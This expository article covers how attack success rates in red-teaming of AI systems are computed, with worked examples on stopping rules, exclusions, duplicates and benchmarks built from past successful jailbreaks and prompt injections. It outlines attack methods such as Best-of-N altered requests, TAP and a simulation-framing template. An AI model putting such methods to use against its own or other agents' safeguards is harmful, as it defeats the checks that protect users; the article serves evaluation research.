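# Stopping Rules, Exclusions and Invalid Runs in Adversarial Testing of AI Systems

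## What an attack rate counts

An adversarial evaluation campaign, also called red teaming, is a planned series of attacks on one AI system to see how it behaves when someone tries to make it misbehave. Testers usually report the result as a percentage, the attack success rate, which readers use to decide whether one system is safer than another or whether a new safeguard helped. The rate depends on the system's defences, but also on how often the testers tried, when they gave up, and how they handled runs that went wrong.

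Most campaigns use one of two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a change to a model's settings, that gets the model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent (a system that can take actions such as sending email) reads while it works, and the agent follows them as if its user had written them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also calls this agent hijacking.

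Developers run campaigns on their own models before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes several, some in-house and some with Gray Swan, a contractor that supplies both attack software and human attackers. Government institutes also run campaigns, including the UK AI Security Institute and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST reports that when staff from both tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together, the model resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor, but the measured success rate rose sharply once the testers built new attacks for it. Other campaigns are public competitions, such as one run by Gray Swan in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models (Dziemian, 2026).

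A campaign consists of test cases, each of which is one attack goal in one setting, such as making an email agent forward a private file. Published work also calls these scenarios, behaviours or environments. An attempt is one try at a test case, ending in a response that someone can judge. Some attack software revises its prompt over many rounds, which makes it unclear what counts as one attempt. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, treats the whole sequence of revisions as one trial with its own budget. A campaign that counted every round separately would have a much larger denominator.

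The judge decides whether an attempt succeeded. It can be a person, a program that checks whether the file left the mailbox, or a second language model that reads the response. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong and gave them to three models. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases, while a language model that scored the content of the answers counted 4.

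### Three rates from one set of results

Suppose testers attack an email agent on four test cases and make five attempts at each, whatever happens. In this invented record, 1 marks a successful attempt and 0 a failed one.

| Test case | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: forward a private file | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B: delete a calendar entry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
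| C: send a payment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D: reveal a password | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Write $m$ for the number of test cases, $n_i$ for the number of attempts on case $i$, and $x_{ij}$ for the result of attempt $j$ on case $i$. The attempt-level rate divides all successes by all counted attempts:

$$\text{attempt-level rate} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} x_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i} = \frac{6}{20} = 30\%.$$

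The first-attempt rate is the share of test cases in which the first attempt succeeds. Only case A qualifies:

$$\text{first-attempt rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_{i1} = \frac{1}{4} = 25\%.$$

The rate within $k$ is the share of test cases in which at least one of the first $k$ attempts succeeds:

$$\text{rate within } k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j \le \min(k,\,n_i)} x_{ij}.$$

For $k = 3$ the rate is 2 out of 4, or 50%, and for $k = 5$ it is 3 out of 4, or 75%. The first-attempt rate is the same formula with $k = 1$. The term $\min(k, n_i)$ allows for cases that received fewer than $k$ attempts. The formula counts these cases correctly if the testers stopped because they had succeeded. If they stopped before $k$ attempts without a success, nobody knows whether a later attempt would have worked. Such a case is censored, but the formula counts it as a failure.

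So the same twenty attempts could be reported as an "attack success rate" of 25%, 30% or 75%. Gaps of this size occur in practice. In Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Sonnet 5 with extended thinking and no added safeguards, 0.93% of attempts succeeded, but at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 9 of 129 test cases (7%). Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2. By the stricter of their judges, none succeeded in the main experiment. When they drew 100 responses to each request and kept the best one, half of the requests counted as successes, although some responses contained incoherent or unrelated text.

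The label also covers different rules for how many attempts must succeed. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on chance variation in jailbreaks, contrasts the usual rule, which requires at least one success in $k$ attempts, with a stricter one, which requires all $k$ to succeed. Under the stricter rule, the invented campaign scores 0% at $k = 5$, because even case A failed once.

Testers can also compute a rate within $k$ from a longer record in more than one way. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) sets out the pass@k formula, which researchers use when testing models on programming tasks. If a case has $c$ successes in $n$ attempts, the formula gives $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ include a success. For $k = 2$ this is 1 for case A, 0.4 for B, 0.4 for C and 0 for D, an average of 45%. Counting only the first two attempts in the table gives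 25%. The pass@k figure uses all twenty results and depends less on their order, but it requires the attempts to be independent draws from the same distribution, which they are not when an attacker learns from each failure.

### The observed rate and the quantity behind it

Readers of a campaign's results want to know how the system would fare against other attacks of the same sort, so they use the observed rate as an estimate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, borrow the distinction between an observed figure and the quantity it estimates from statistics and from measurement theory in the social sciences. In a clinical trial, the share of patients who survive three years is an observed figure, which estimates the probability of surviving three years in the wider population of patients. Comparing three-year survival under one drug with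 two-year survival under another would be invalid however many patients took part, because the two figures estimate different things.

Chouldechova and colleagues say that defining what an attack rate measures requires stating what counts as a success, which population of goals the test cases come from, and under what conditions the attacker works. It also requires stating how results on single attempts are combined into a result for the test case, since that determines which probability the campaign estimates. They consider the phrase "attack success rate" misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, while the published figures are shares of goals. That is true of much of the jailbreak literature they review, but Gray Swan's competition and Anthropic's system card both use the term for shares of attempts.

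Let $p_i$ be the chance that a single attempt on case $i$ succeeds, and suppose that it stays the same from one attempt to the next. In the invented campaign, the first-attempt rate of 25% and the attempt-level rate of 30% then both estimate the average of the $p_i$ over the population of test cases, and differ only by chance. The rate within five attempts, 75%, estimates a different quantity, the average of $1 - (1 - p_i)^5$, so no amount of extra data would bring it down to the other two. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, for a single request with a 1% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success within 90 attempts is about 60%.

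A reader also cannot convert one quantity into the other from the averages alone. If every test case has $p_i = 0.1$, the expected success rate is 10% on the first attempt and 65% within ten. If one case in ten always succeeds and the rest never do, both rates are 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder form of this with two Llama 2 models and 100 harmful prompts. As they raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, the average success rate on a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest settings. The rate within 49 attempts rose because many prompts went from practically no chance of success to a small one.

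### How stopping and leaving out change the quantity

A stopping rule is the condition that ends the attempts on a test case or ends the campaign. Some stopping rules affect only the precision of the estimate. If testers decide in advance to make two attempts on each case instead of five, the attempt-level rate still estimates the average of the $p_i$, but with more noise.

Stopping at the first success can change the measured rate even when the agent and its responses stay the same. Applied to the table, this rule leaves one attempt on case A, three on B, and five each on C and D. The first-attempt rate and the rate within five are unchanged, but the attempt-level rate drops from 30% to 3 out of 14, or 21%. If an analyst instead computes a success rate for each case and averages the four, a method *Cortex* distinguishes from pooling, the result rises from 30% to 38%.

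Stopping at the first success can lower the attempt-level rate even in a very large campaign. Suppose half the cases are easy, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. Five attempts on every case give an attempt-level rate of 27.5%. If the testers instead stop at the first success, with an attempt cap (the most attempts allowed on one case) of five, an easy case takes 1.9 attempts on average and a hard one 4.5. Hard cases then supply 70% of the attempts in the log, and the attempt-level rate falls to 18.5%. Testing ten times as many cases would estimate the 18.5% more precisely but would not bring it closer to 27.5%.

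Excluding a test case or an attempt from the reported figure also changes what the rate measures if the reason for the exclusion is connected to how the attack went. Suppose the testers drop case D because every attempt on it failed and they suspect the attack was impossible. The attempt-level rate rises to 40%, the first-attempt rate to 33% and the rate within five attempts to 100%. These figures now describe a different population, the test cases on which the attack had shown some promise. If a disk failure had instead erased one case at random, the campaign would have estimated the same quantity as before from a smaller sample.

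Sometimes it is legitimate to compute the rate either over all the attacks planted or over only those the model encountered. In a browser test of Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models, Anthropic computed it as a percentage of the attacks that each model encountered. If an agent opens the poisoned web page in 80 of 100 attempts and obeys the hidden instruction in 8, it obeys 10% of the attacks it reads and 8% of those planted. A developer who wants to train the model better would look at the first figure, while a customer who wants to know how exposed the product is might prefer the second, since an agent that never opens the page is safe from it.

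Kaur (2026) concludes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate is not a property of a model, because it changes with the way testers elicit harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, even when the model stays the same. The rate is not arbitrary, but readers have to guess what it measures if it is reported without these details. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%, in which one method had 392 attempts per prompt and the other had one.

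### Searching and measuring

Stopping at the first success is often right. A team looking for flaws to repair learns little from making the email agent leak the same file again, and it can use the remaining attempts on another test case. In the invented campaign, the testers who stopped early found the same three weak points in 14 attempts that the other testers found in 20. One reproducible success is enough for this purpose because it shows that the flaw exists.

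One successful attack does not establish how common a flaw is. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a successful jailbreak demonstrates a vulnerability but does not show how consistently the attack works across requests and models, or how much effort it takes. Measuring this requires attempts that someone looking only for a flaw would consider wasted, including repeated tries at a case where an attack has already succeeded.

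Chouldechova and colleagues concede that their argument does not apply to all red teaming. Some of it serves as what they call an "existence proof", which produces examples of bad behaviour and reveals unforeseen problems without trying to quantify them. Their objections apply when someone turns the results into rates that others might compare.

The two purposes are easily mixed, because anyone can divide the successes in a search's log by the attempts. Anthropic's system card reports on a bug bounty, a contest with cash prizes for working attacks, in which each participant could submit at most one successful attack per test case and model. That rule makes sense for collecting many different attacks from many people. The card also reports that 0.19% of all valid attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 in the contest succeeded. A participant could add any number of failures to that denominator, but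 only one success per test case to the numerator. The figure fairly describes what happened in the contest, but it is a poor estimate of the chance that a practised attacker's next attempt will work, and is probably too low.

To interpret an attack rate, a reader needs to know why the testers stopped. They may have reached a number of attempts fixed in advance, succeeded once, run out of budget, or felt that the case was hopeless. The reader also needs to know what the testers excluded, whether they chose the exclusions before or after they saw results, and how they counted invalid runs, in which the software crashed, a provider blocked the response, or the judge could not reach a verdict. According to *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of penetration testing with language models, most test software silently records an attempt it cannot score as an unsuccessful attack, which makes the target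 look safer than it is.

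## Choosing the test cases and fixing exclusions in advance

Testers usually have more candidate test cases than they report on. Whether leaving some out raises or lowers the rate depends on how the attacks fare on the dropped cases. Suppose testers drop a share $w$ of the cases, and attacks succeed at rate $r_d$ on the dropped cases and $r_k$ on the kept ones. If $r$ is the rate over all cases, then

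$$r_k - r = w\,(r_k - r_d).$$

The rate rises if attacks did worse on the dropped cases than on the rest, and falls if they did better.

### Common reasons for leaving a case out

Some agents cannot do the task in which the attack is embedded. Suppose testers run 100 cases without an attack and the agent fails 30 of them. They then attack all 100 and succeed in 14 of the 70 cases the agent can do and 1 of the 30 it cannot. The attack success rate is 15% over all cases and 20% over the 70. A developer can use the 20% to see how often an attack diverts an agent that can otherwise do the task. A company that plans to give the agent all 100 tasks would want the 15%, but that figure is lower partly because the agent fails some tasks anyway, and an agent that never finds the payment form cannot send money to a thief. A successor that could do all 100 tasks and was just as easy to divert would score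 20% over all cases and look less secure than the model it replaced.

The one success among the 30 dropped cases shows that an agent can do harm without finishing its job, so testers who report on the other 70 should still mention it. Testers also need a rule for how many trial runs an agent must fail before they drop a case. An agent that completes a task half the time will fail a single trial run half the time, so dropping cases after one failure makes the exclusions partly random. If testers drop a case only when the agent fails all three trial runs, they lose such a case one time in eight.

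In other cases the agent never opens the poisoned page. Dropping these cases gives the higher of the two rates discussed earlier, the one over attacks the agent encountered. Testers can avoid having to decide whether to drop them by building the test from environments in which the agent always views the attack, as Anthropic did for its browser tests of Claude Opus 5. Every model is then tested on the same cases. If testers instead discard unread attacks afterwards, each model's rate covers a different set of cases, depending on which pages it opened.

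A goal may also turn out to be harmless, such as deleting the calendar entry for a meeting that has already taken place. Agents probably follow harmless instructions more readily than harmful ones, so dropping these goals probably lowers the rate. The rate for the remaining cases measures how often an attacker can make the agent do something its user would mind. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, dealt with this when designing their competition by choosing harmful actions that resemble the agent's current work but that the user would clearly not want, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read.

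Judging whether a goal is harmless is riskier after the attacks, because people tend to check only the successes. Suppose attacks succeed in 20 of 100 cases, and 40% of the goals are harmless among both successes and failures. A reviewer who checks every case keeps 60, including 12 successes, so the success rate stays at 20%. A reviewer who checks only the successes correctly removes 8 of them but keeps all 80 failures, which understates the rate at 12 out of 92, or 13%.

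Testers also retire cases that every current model withstands. If 60 of 100 cases no longer produce any successful attacks and the other 40 produce 8, retiring the 60 raises the attack success rate from 8% to 20% even though the model has not changed. The remaining cases show where models still differ, but they cannot show whether an old weakness has returned, so a developer has reason to keep running the retired cases separately.

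Anthropic stopped reporting a whole benchmark for this reason. Claude models had been at or near the best possible score on Agent Red Teaming (ART), which Gray Swan built from an earlier competition, for several releases. Other developers' models had not all reached that point, so the benchmark could still separate some models. In the last ART results Anthropic published, Claude Sonnet 5 was more robust than every non-Claude model it tested.

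### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the Gray Swan competition mentioned earlier, combined several of these choices. It ran for three weeks with 464 participants, offered $40,000 in prizes and covered 13 models from nine developers. Each scenario presented an agent partway through an ordinary task, with a marked place where the participant could insert text, such as the body of an email or a comment in a code file. To succeed, the attack had to make the agent take the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, keep its final reply from revealing the attack. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model scored the reply.

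Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of these also met the second condition, the test on the reply. Its published rate was therefore 8.5%, the highest of the 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%.

#### Duplicates

Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicate attacks on the same model and scenario before computing any rates. Removing duplicates can raise or lower the success rate, depending on which attacks people repeat. Suppose 100 attempts include 6 successes and 40 copies of one failing text. Keeping one copy raises the rate from 6% to 6 out of 61, or 10%. If a participant had instead sent one reliable attack 20 times, and 5 other attempts had succeeded, the rate would fall from 25% to 6 out of 81, or 7%. The new rate describes distinct attack texts rather than tries. It also loses some information about reliability, because the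 same text can work on one try and fail on the next.

The organisers found duplicates by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a text. Changing one character changes the hash, so near-copies stayed in. One participant contributed 63 successful submissions based on a single template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation. Together, these submissions covered 21 scenarios and 9 models. Dziemian and colleagues also note that some participants tried one strategy many times. They left these attempts in because they saw no clearly right way to remove them.

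#### The pilot wave

The competition opened with a pilot, wave 0, which had 4 scenarios, followed by two main waves with 37 scenarios in total. Dziemian and colleagues excluded the pilot's results from their final reporting. Leaving out a pilot can raise or lower the attack success rate, because pilot participants are still learning the interface, but the scenarios may also have loopholes that the organisers later close. The remaining results measure how models fare on the settled version of the test.

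Not all of the published counts follow this exclusion. The paper's headline figure of 8,648 successes covers 41 scenarios, which are the pilot's 4 plus the other 37. The results by model use only the 37. Participants' attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of these (35%) and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. Three models that cannot process images were tested on only 29, because the organisers left out the eight scenarios in which the agent operates a computer through screenshots.

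It is less clear whether the total of 271,588 attempts includes the pilot. The paper gives success rates with 95% intervals for each type of agent, and a reader can work back from these to the number of attempts. For a rate $p$ whose interval extends a distance $h$ to either side, the usual formula gives

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,p\,(1-p)}{h^2}.$$

For agents that call tools, the rate is 4.82%, with an interval of 4.68% to 4.96%, which implies about 90,000 attempts. The same calculation gives about 38,000 for computer use and 85,000 for coding. The sum is about 213,000, which is 58,000 less than the published total, and rounding in the intervals cannot explain the difference. If the organisers used this formula, the missing attempts may be those of the pilot, in which case the rate for the main waves would be about 3.6% instead of the 3.2% that the published totals imply. The paper's introduction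 gives another total, of more than 240,000.

#### Chats and submissions

The organisers counted attempts both as chats and as submissions. A chat is one attack sent to one model in one scenario. After seeing the agent's response, the participant decided whether to submit the attack for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the 271,588 chats and 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

Dziemian and colleagues divide by chats for their published rates, which is the better choice for judging a model. Dividing by submissions leaves out three quarters of the attempts, and the attackers chose which ones after seeing the responses. The resulting 12.8% therefore depends heavily on how well participants could recognise a success and how willing they were to submit a doubtful one. The chat rate has a smaller fault in the other direction, because it counts successful attacks that nobody submitted as failures,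 although no judge looked at them. With prizes on offer, there were probably few of these.

#### Free choice of targets

Participants could switch freely between models and scenarios. To keep them from targeting a particular developer, the organisers hid the models' names and gave each participant a different set of aliases. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 received 12,000. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

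Two equally secure models can have different attack success rates if participants divide their attempts differently between scenarios. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in an easy scenario and 1% of the time in a hard one, whichever model the agent uses. If participants make 80% of their attempts against model A in the easy scenario, but only 20% of their attempts against model B, the overall rates are 8.2% for A and 2.8% for B. Averaging the scenarios' separate rates with equal weight would give 5.5% for both.

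Dziemian and colleagues argue that the ranking of the models reflects real differences. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and this number had no clear relation to the success rate. This is not conclusive, because the same number of people could still have spent their time on different scenarios. The breakdown by type of agent is stronger evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 16.2% for computer use and 8.9% for tool use, compared with 1.1% and 0.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. The ratio is about fifteen to one in both, so a different mix of these two types cannot explain the gap. Smaller differences between models are harder to interpret, and the organisers advise against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in real use.

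### Benchmarks built from attacks that worked

After a competition, organisers often keep the successful attacks and run them against other models. This takes little work and gives every model the same attacks, but it changes what the success rate measures, because every attack has already worked against at least one model.

Suppose that 90% of candidate attacks succeed 1% of the time and the other 10% succeed half the time. The average success rate is 5.9%. Now try each attack once and keep those that succeed. Most of the weak attacks drop out, and the strong ones make up 85% of those kept. Run the kept attacks again on the same model, and 42.5% succeed. If $p$ is the chance that an attack picked at random succeeds, the expected rate among the kept attacks is

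$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.5^2}{0.059} = 42.5\%.$$

This is always at least as high as the average of $p$, and the gap grows with the variation between attacks. The model is no weaker than before. The 5.9% is how often a candidate attack works, and the 42.5% is how often an attack works again after it has worked once. Every kept attack had succeeded in its only try, yet more than half of them fail when repeated.

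Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark in this way. They sampled up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, for a total of 2,679 attacks across all 41 scenarios, including the pilot's. When they ran these against the same 13 models, the attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 8.5% in the competition, and 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 0.5%. They expected the increase because the benchmark contains only attacks that had worked on at least one model. Many attacks failed when repeated on the model they had first worked on, although at least half worked again for the Claude and GPT models.

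The rates in such a benchmark also depend on which models the attacks came from. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. The cap of nine attacks per pair limited the weaker models' share, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still supplied 344 attacks and Opus 4.5 supplied 44. A benchmark with the same number of attacks from each model would probably have produced higher rates.

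A model also does worse on attacks that people developed against it, and the organisers left those attacks in each model's test. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.5% of the time, or about 67 times. If at least half of the 44 attacks developed against it worked again, they produced at least 22 of those successes, about a third of the total, while making up under 2% of the attacks. Without those 44 attacks, the rate would be 1.7% or less.

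The ART benchmark has the same structure. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes the earlier competition, reports that more than 60,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, a little over 3%. The organisers put the successful attacks through a stricter judge and then sampled up to five for each combination of model and scenario. A single attack from the resulting set of 4,700 broke models in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten attacks brought most models close to 100%. The stricter judge removed some false successes, which could only make the remaining attacks stronger on average.

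#### The figures for Claude Opus 5

The benchmark that replaced ART in Anthropic's system cards comes from a later Gray Swan competition, with 28 new scenarios. After removing duplicates, Anthropic says, "we selected 1,130 attacks that showed high transferability across target models", meaning attacks that worked on several of the models. The card gives no threshold for "high". Attacks had a success rate of 0.2% against Claude Opus 5 at one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The rates were 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested the Claude models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included additional safeguards.

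These figures measure how well attacks that worked on other models carry over to a new one. Selecting attacks that work widely should raise the success rate by removing the many weak ones, but using attacks developed against other models lowers it, because none are tailored to Opus 5. The net effect is unknown, so the 0.2% is not an estimate of how often a new attack on Opus 5 would succeed. In the browser tests, where professional red-teamers supplied the attacks, 3.7% of attempts against the same model succeeded when it had extended thinking and no added safeguards. The tasks also differed, so the attacks may explain only part of that gap.

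The comparison between models is more useful than the absolute rates, provided that none of them was a target in the competition. Anthropic marks Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable because participants had attacked it to produce the benchmark. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic attaches the same warning to its own Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5's rate is lower partly because the older model was tested on attacks that people had developed against it. Without the warning, the whole difference would have looked like a gain in security.

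After the earlier arena, Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks on its own models to help it make those models more robust. If developers also received the later competition's attacks and trained on them, their new models could resist this benchmark better than they resist new attacks.

### Before the attacks, without the outcomes, or with them

The reasons for excluding a case matter less if testers can pick among them after seeing the results. With six optional exclusions, they could compute 64 rates from one campaign and report the one they liked. Writing the rules down before the first attack prevents this. The rules have to be specific enough to apply without further judgement, such as "drop a case if the agent fails the task in three runs without an attack".

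An exclusion rule can change what the rate measures even if the testers fix it in advance. For example, dropping the tasks the agent cannot do still raises the rate from 15% to 20%. But deciding in advance lets a reader tell what the 20% refers to and know that the testers did not choose the rule because it gave a higher rate.

Testers can't foresee every problem. Suppose attacks have succeeded in 20 of 100 cases when the testers realise that some goals are ambiguous. Ten cases have this defect, two of them successes and eight failures. The testers could give all 100 case files to a reviewer who sees the task, the environment and the goal but no transcripts or results. If the reviewer finds all ten, the rate is 18 out of 90, or 20%. If the reviewer finds only six, the rate will probably still be close to 20%, because the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the outcomes.

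A developer who looks for problems only among the successes would drop two cases and report 18 out of 98, or 18.4%. A company selling attack software, looking only among the failures, would drop eight and report 20 out of 92, or 21.7%. Both could defend every exclusion. Hiding the outcomes from the reviewer would not help if the developer sent only the 20 successful cases, because the developer would already have selected them by outcome. The reviewer needs to receive every case, or at least a random sample of the failures mixed in with the successes.

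The distortion is larger when successes are rare. In Anthropic's computer-use tests, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 1 of 14 scenarios. Excluding that scenario afterwards as defective would have reduced the result from 7% to zero. Anthropic reported it, but anyone reading the results of a campaign with so few successes would want to know whether the testers had removed other scenarios.

When a benchmark consists of attacks that succeeded in the past, whether the exclusions were made in advance depends on the model being tested. For a new model such as Opus 5, they were, because people chose the attacks before anyone had tested it. For a model in the source competition, the exclusions were late and unblinded, because people chose the attacks after seeing which ones had beaten it. This difference justifies Anthropic's warnings about comparability.

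Late exclusion is still the right decision when a test case proves broken. In one case from the invented email campaign, the attacker tried five times to make the agent reveal a password and failed each time. If the testers later find that the mailbox never contained a password, the agent could not have revealed one, and the five failures give no information about its security. Keeping the case because the plan allowed no late exclusions would mean reporting a rate that the testers know to be wrong. The opposite fault is also possible, if a faulty checking program records a success whatever the agent does.

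Dropping the case for this defect differs from dropping it because the attacks failed, since anyone can confirm the defect from the mailbox without knowing the results, and the testers can look for the same defect in every other case. They need to check the other cases because an impossible case looks just like a well-defended one and nobody is likely to investigate it, whereas a developer will probably look closely at a surprising success.

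Testers should repair a faulty case if they can and rerun it on every model, which keeps the original set of questions intact. If they can't, they can report the rate with and without that case.

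## When to stop attacking a single test case

Testers need a rule for how long to keep attacking each test case. One option is to make the same number of attempts, $k$, on every case, regardless of the results. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) did this when testing Codex, a model that writes programs, by drawing 200 programs for each problem. The other common option is to stop at the first success or, if there is none, at a set cap on attempts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to compare jailbreak methods, with a cap of 100 calls to the model under attack.

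### What each rule costs and which rates it allows

If each attempt on a case succeeds with chance $p$, stopping at the first success with a cap of $B$ takes, on average,

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^B}{p}$$

attempts. With a cap of 10, this is 2.0 attempts for a case with a 50% chance and 9.6 for a case with a 1% chance, so nearly all of the saving comes from easy cases. One of the attacks that He and colleagues ran, called Best-of-N, keeps sending randomly altered versions of a request, for example with scrambled letters. It broke Llama 3.1 8B on 96% of 200 requests and needed 27.4 calls per request on average. Making 100 calls on every request would have taken 20,000 calls instead of about 5,500. Against GPT-4o, where the attack broke only 54.5% of the requests, the average was 64.2 calls and the saving about a third.

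Stopping at the first success can save more when the cap on attempts is higher. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), who introduced the attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, stopped at the first success or after 10,000 attempts. They put the cost of attacking GPT-4o at \$86.60 for 1,000 attempts and \$866 for 10,000. The cost rises exactly tenfold, so it appears to include every attempt up to the limit, with no early stopping. Judging by the success rates they publish alongside these costs, stopping at the first success would probably reduce the \$866 to a little under a fifth of that amount.

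Testers can run a fixed number of attempts all at once, which is a practical advantage. To stop at the first success, they have to see each result before making the next attempt, or work in batches and accept a few unnecessary attempts.

The rules also differ in what testers can compute afterwards.

| Quantity | $k$ attempts on every case | Stop at first success, cap of $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| First-attempt rate | Yes | Yes |
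| Rate within $j$, for any $j$ up to $k$ | Yes | Yes, if every unbroken case reaches the cap |
| Attempt-level rate as an estimate of the average chance per attempt | Yes | No |
| Share of cases in which all $k$ attempts succeed | Yes | No |

Stopping at the first success does not change the share of cases broken within $j$ attempts, because later attempts cannot undo a success. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats sampling until a success or the $N$th attempt as equivalent to making $N$ attempts in parallel. Testers who record the attempt on which each case broke can plot this share for every $j$ up to $N$ from a single set of runs. He and colleagues plotted such curves for Best-of-N and for TAP, an attack in which a second language model writes and refines the prompts. Within 5 calls to Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had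 the higher success rate, at 60.5% compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N had reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%.

This works only if every unbroken case reaches the cap and no false positive from the judge ends the attempts early. An attack that uses a short list of fixed templates can safely stop before the cap, because with the temperature at zero the model should give the same answer each time it sees the same prompt. Once all eight templates have failed, a ninth call can only repeat one of them, so He and colleagues use the rate within eight calls as the rate for every larger number of calls.

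Testers who stop at the first success also learn little about how reliably an attack works on a case, because they record at most one success per case. Hughes and colleagues had to test this separately by sending successful prompts to the model again, and only about 20% of the responses were harmful.

### Why pooling the attempts gives too low a rate

Take the earlier example in which testers stop at the first success and half the cases are easy, with a 50% chance per attempt, but give the hard half a 1% chance instead of 5% and raise the cap from five to 10. The average chance per attempt is 25.5%. Within 10 attempts, 99.9% of the easy cases break and 9.6% of the hard ones, so the rate within 10 is 54.7%, just as it would be with ten attempts on every case. Dividing all successes by all attempts, however, gives

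$$\frac{0.999 + 0.096}{1.998 + 9.562} \approx 9.5\%.$$

The pooled figure is the average chance of success across cases, weighted by the number of attempts each case received. Hard cases are half of the cases but receive 82.7% of the attempts, so the pooled figure is $0.173 \times 50\% + 0.827 \times 1\% \approx 9.5\%$.

The size of the error depends on the cap:

| Attempt cap | Pooled successes over attempts | Rate within the cap |
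|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 5 | 14.9% | 50.9% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 54.7% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 81.7% |
| None | 2.0% | 100% |

Raising the cap from 10 to 100 reduces the pooled figure by almost three quarters, even though the attack and the system stay the same and the testers break more cases. If every case had the same chance of success, the pooled figure would be close to that chance in a large campaign, whatever the cap.

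Real test cases vary widely in how likely each attempt is to succeed. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed Best-of-N results for 159 harmful requests. For most models, they found a long tail of requests with a very small chance of success per attempt. Llama 3 8B was the exception, with at least one successful attack on every request within the number of attempts allowed.

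The results in *Fair ASR* show the distortion in real data. For Best-of-N against Llama 3.1 8B, dividing the 96% success rate by the average of 27.4 calls gives a pooled rate of 3.5%. But 43.5% of the requests broke within 5 calls. If each call on a given request independently has the same chance of success, the share of requests broken within 5 calls can be at most five times the per-call chance averaged across requests. That average is therefore at least 8.7%, about two and a half times the pooled rate.

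### Why averaging 1/N gives too high a rate

An analyst who notices that hard cases dominate the pooled figure may decide to give every case equal weight. If a case broke on attempt $N$, it had one success in $N$ attempts, so the analyst records a success rate of $1/N$ and averages these over the cases. This makes the opposite error. With a true chance of $p$ on every attempt and no cap, the expected value is

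$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n}\,p(1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{-p\ln p}{1-p}.$$

For $p = 10\%$ this comes to 25.6%. One case in ten breaks on the first attempt and adds 1 to the total. These cases alone bring the average up to the correct 10%, and every case that breaks later pushes it higher. A cap of 10 attempts, with unbroken cases counted as zero, only lowers the average to 23.5%.

In the campaign with equal numbers of easy and hard cases, averaging $1/N$ gives 36.1%. A tester could report an attack rate of 9.5% or 36.1% from the same log, when the true average chance of success per attempt is 25.5%.

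Hughes and colleagues used $1/N$ as the estimated chance of success for each broken request in one of their methods for forecasting success rates at higher numbers of attempts. Their main method for drawing the success curve has a related problem, because they smoothed the curve by reshuffling each request's recorded results many times. A request that broke on attempt 50 has 49 failures and one success on record. A random shuffle puts the success first 2% of the time, and then counts the request as broken after one attempt, although the original run correctly counted it as unbroken at that point. Shuffling can therefore only raise the curve before the cap, and leaves it unchanged at the cap. If the procedure worked as they describe it, their success rates for small numbers of attempts are probably somewhat too high.

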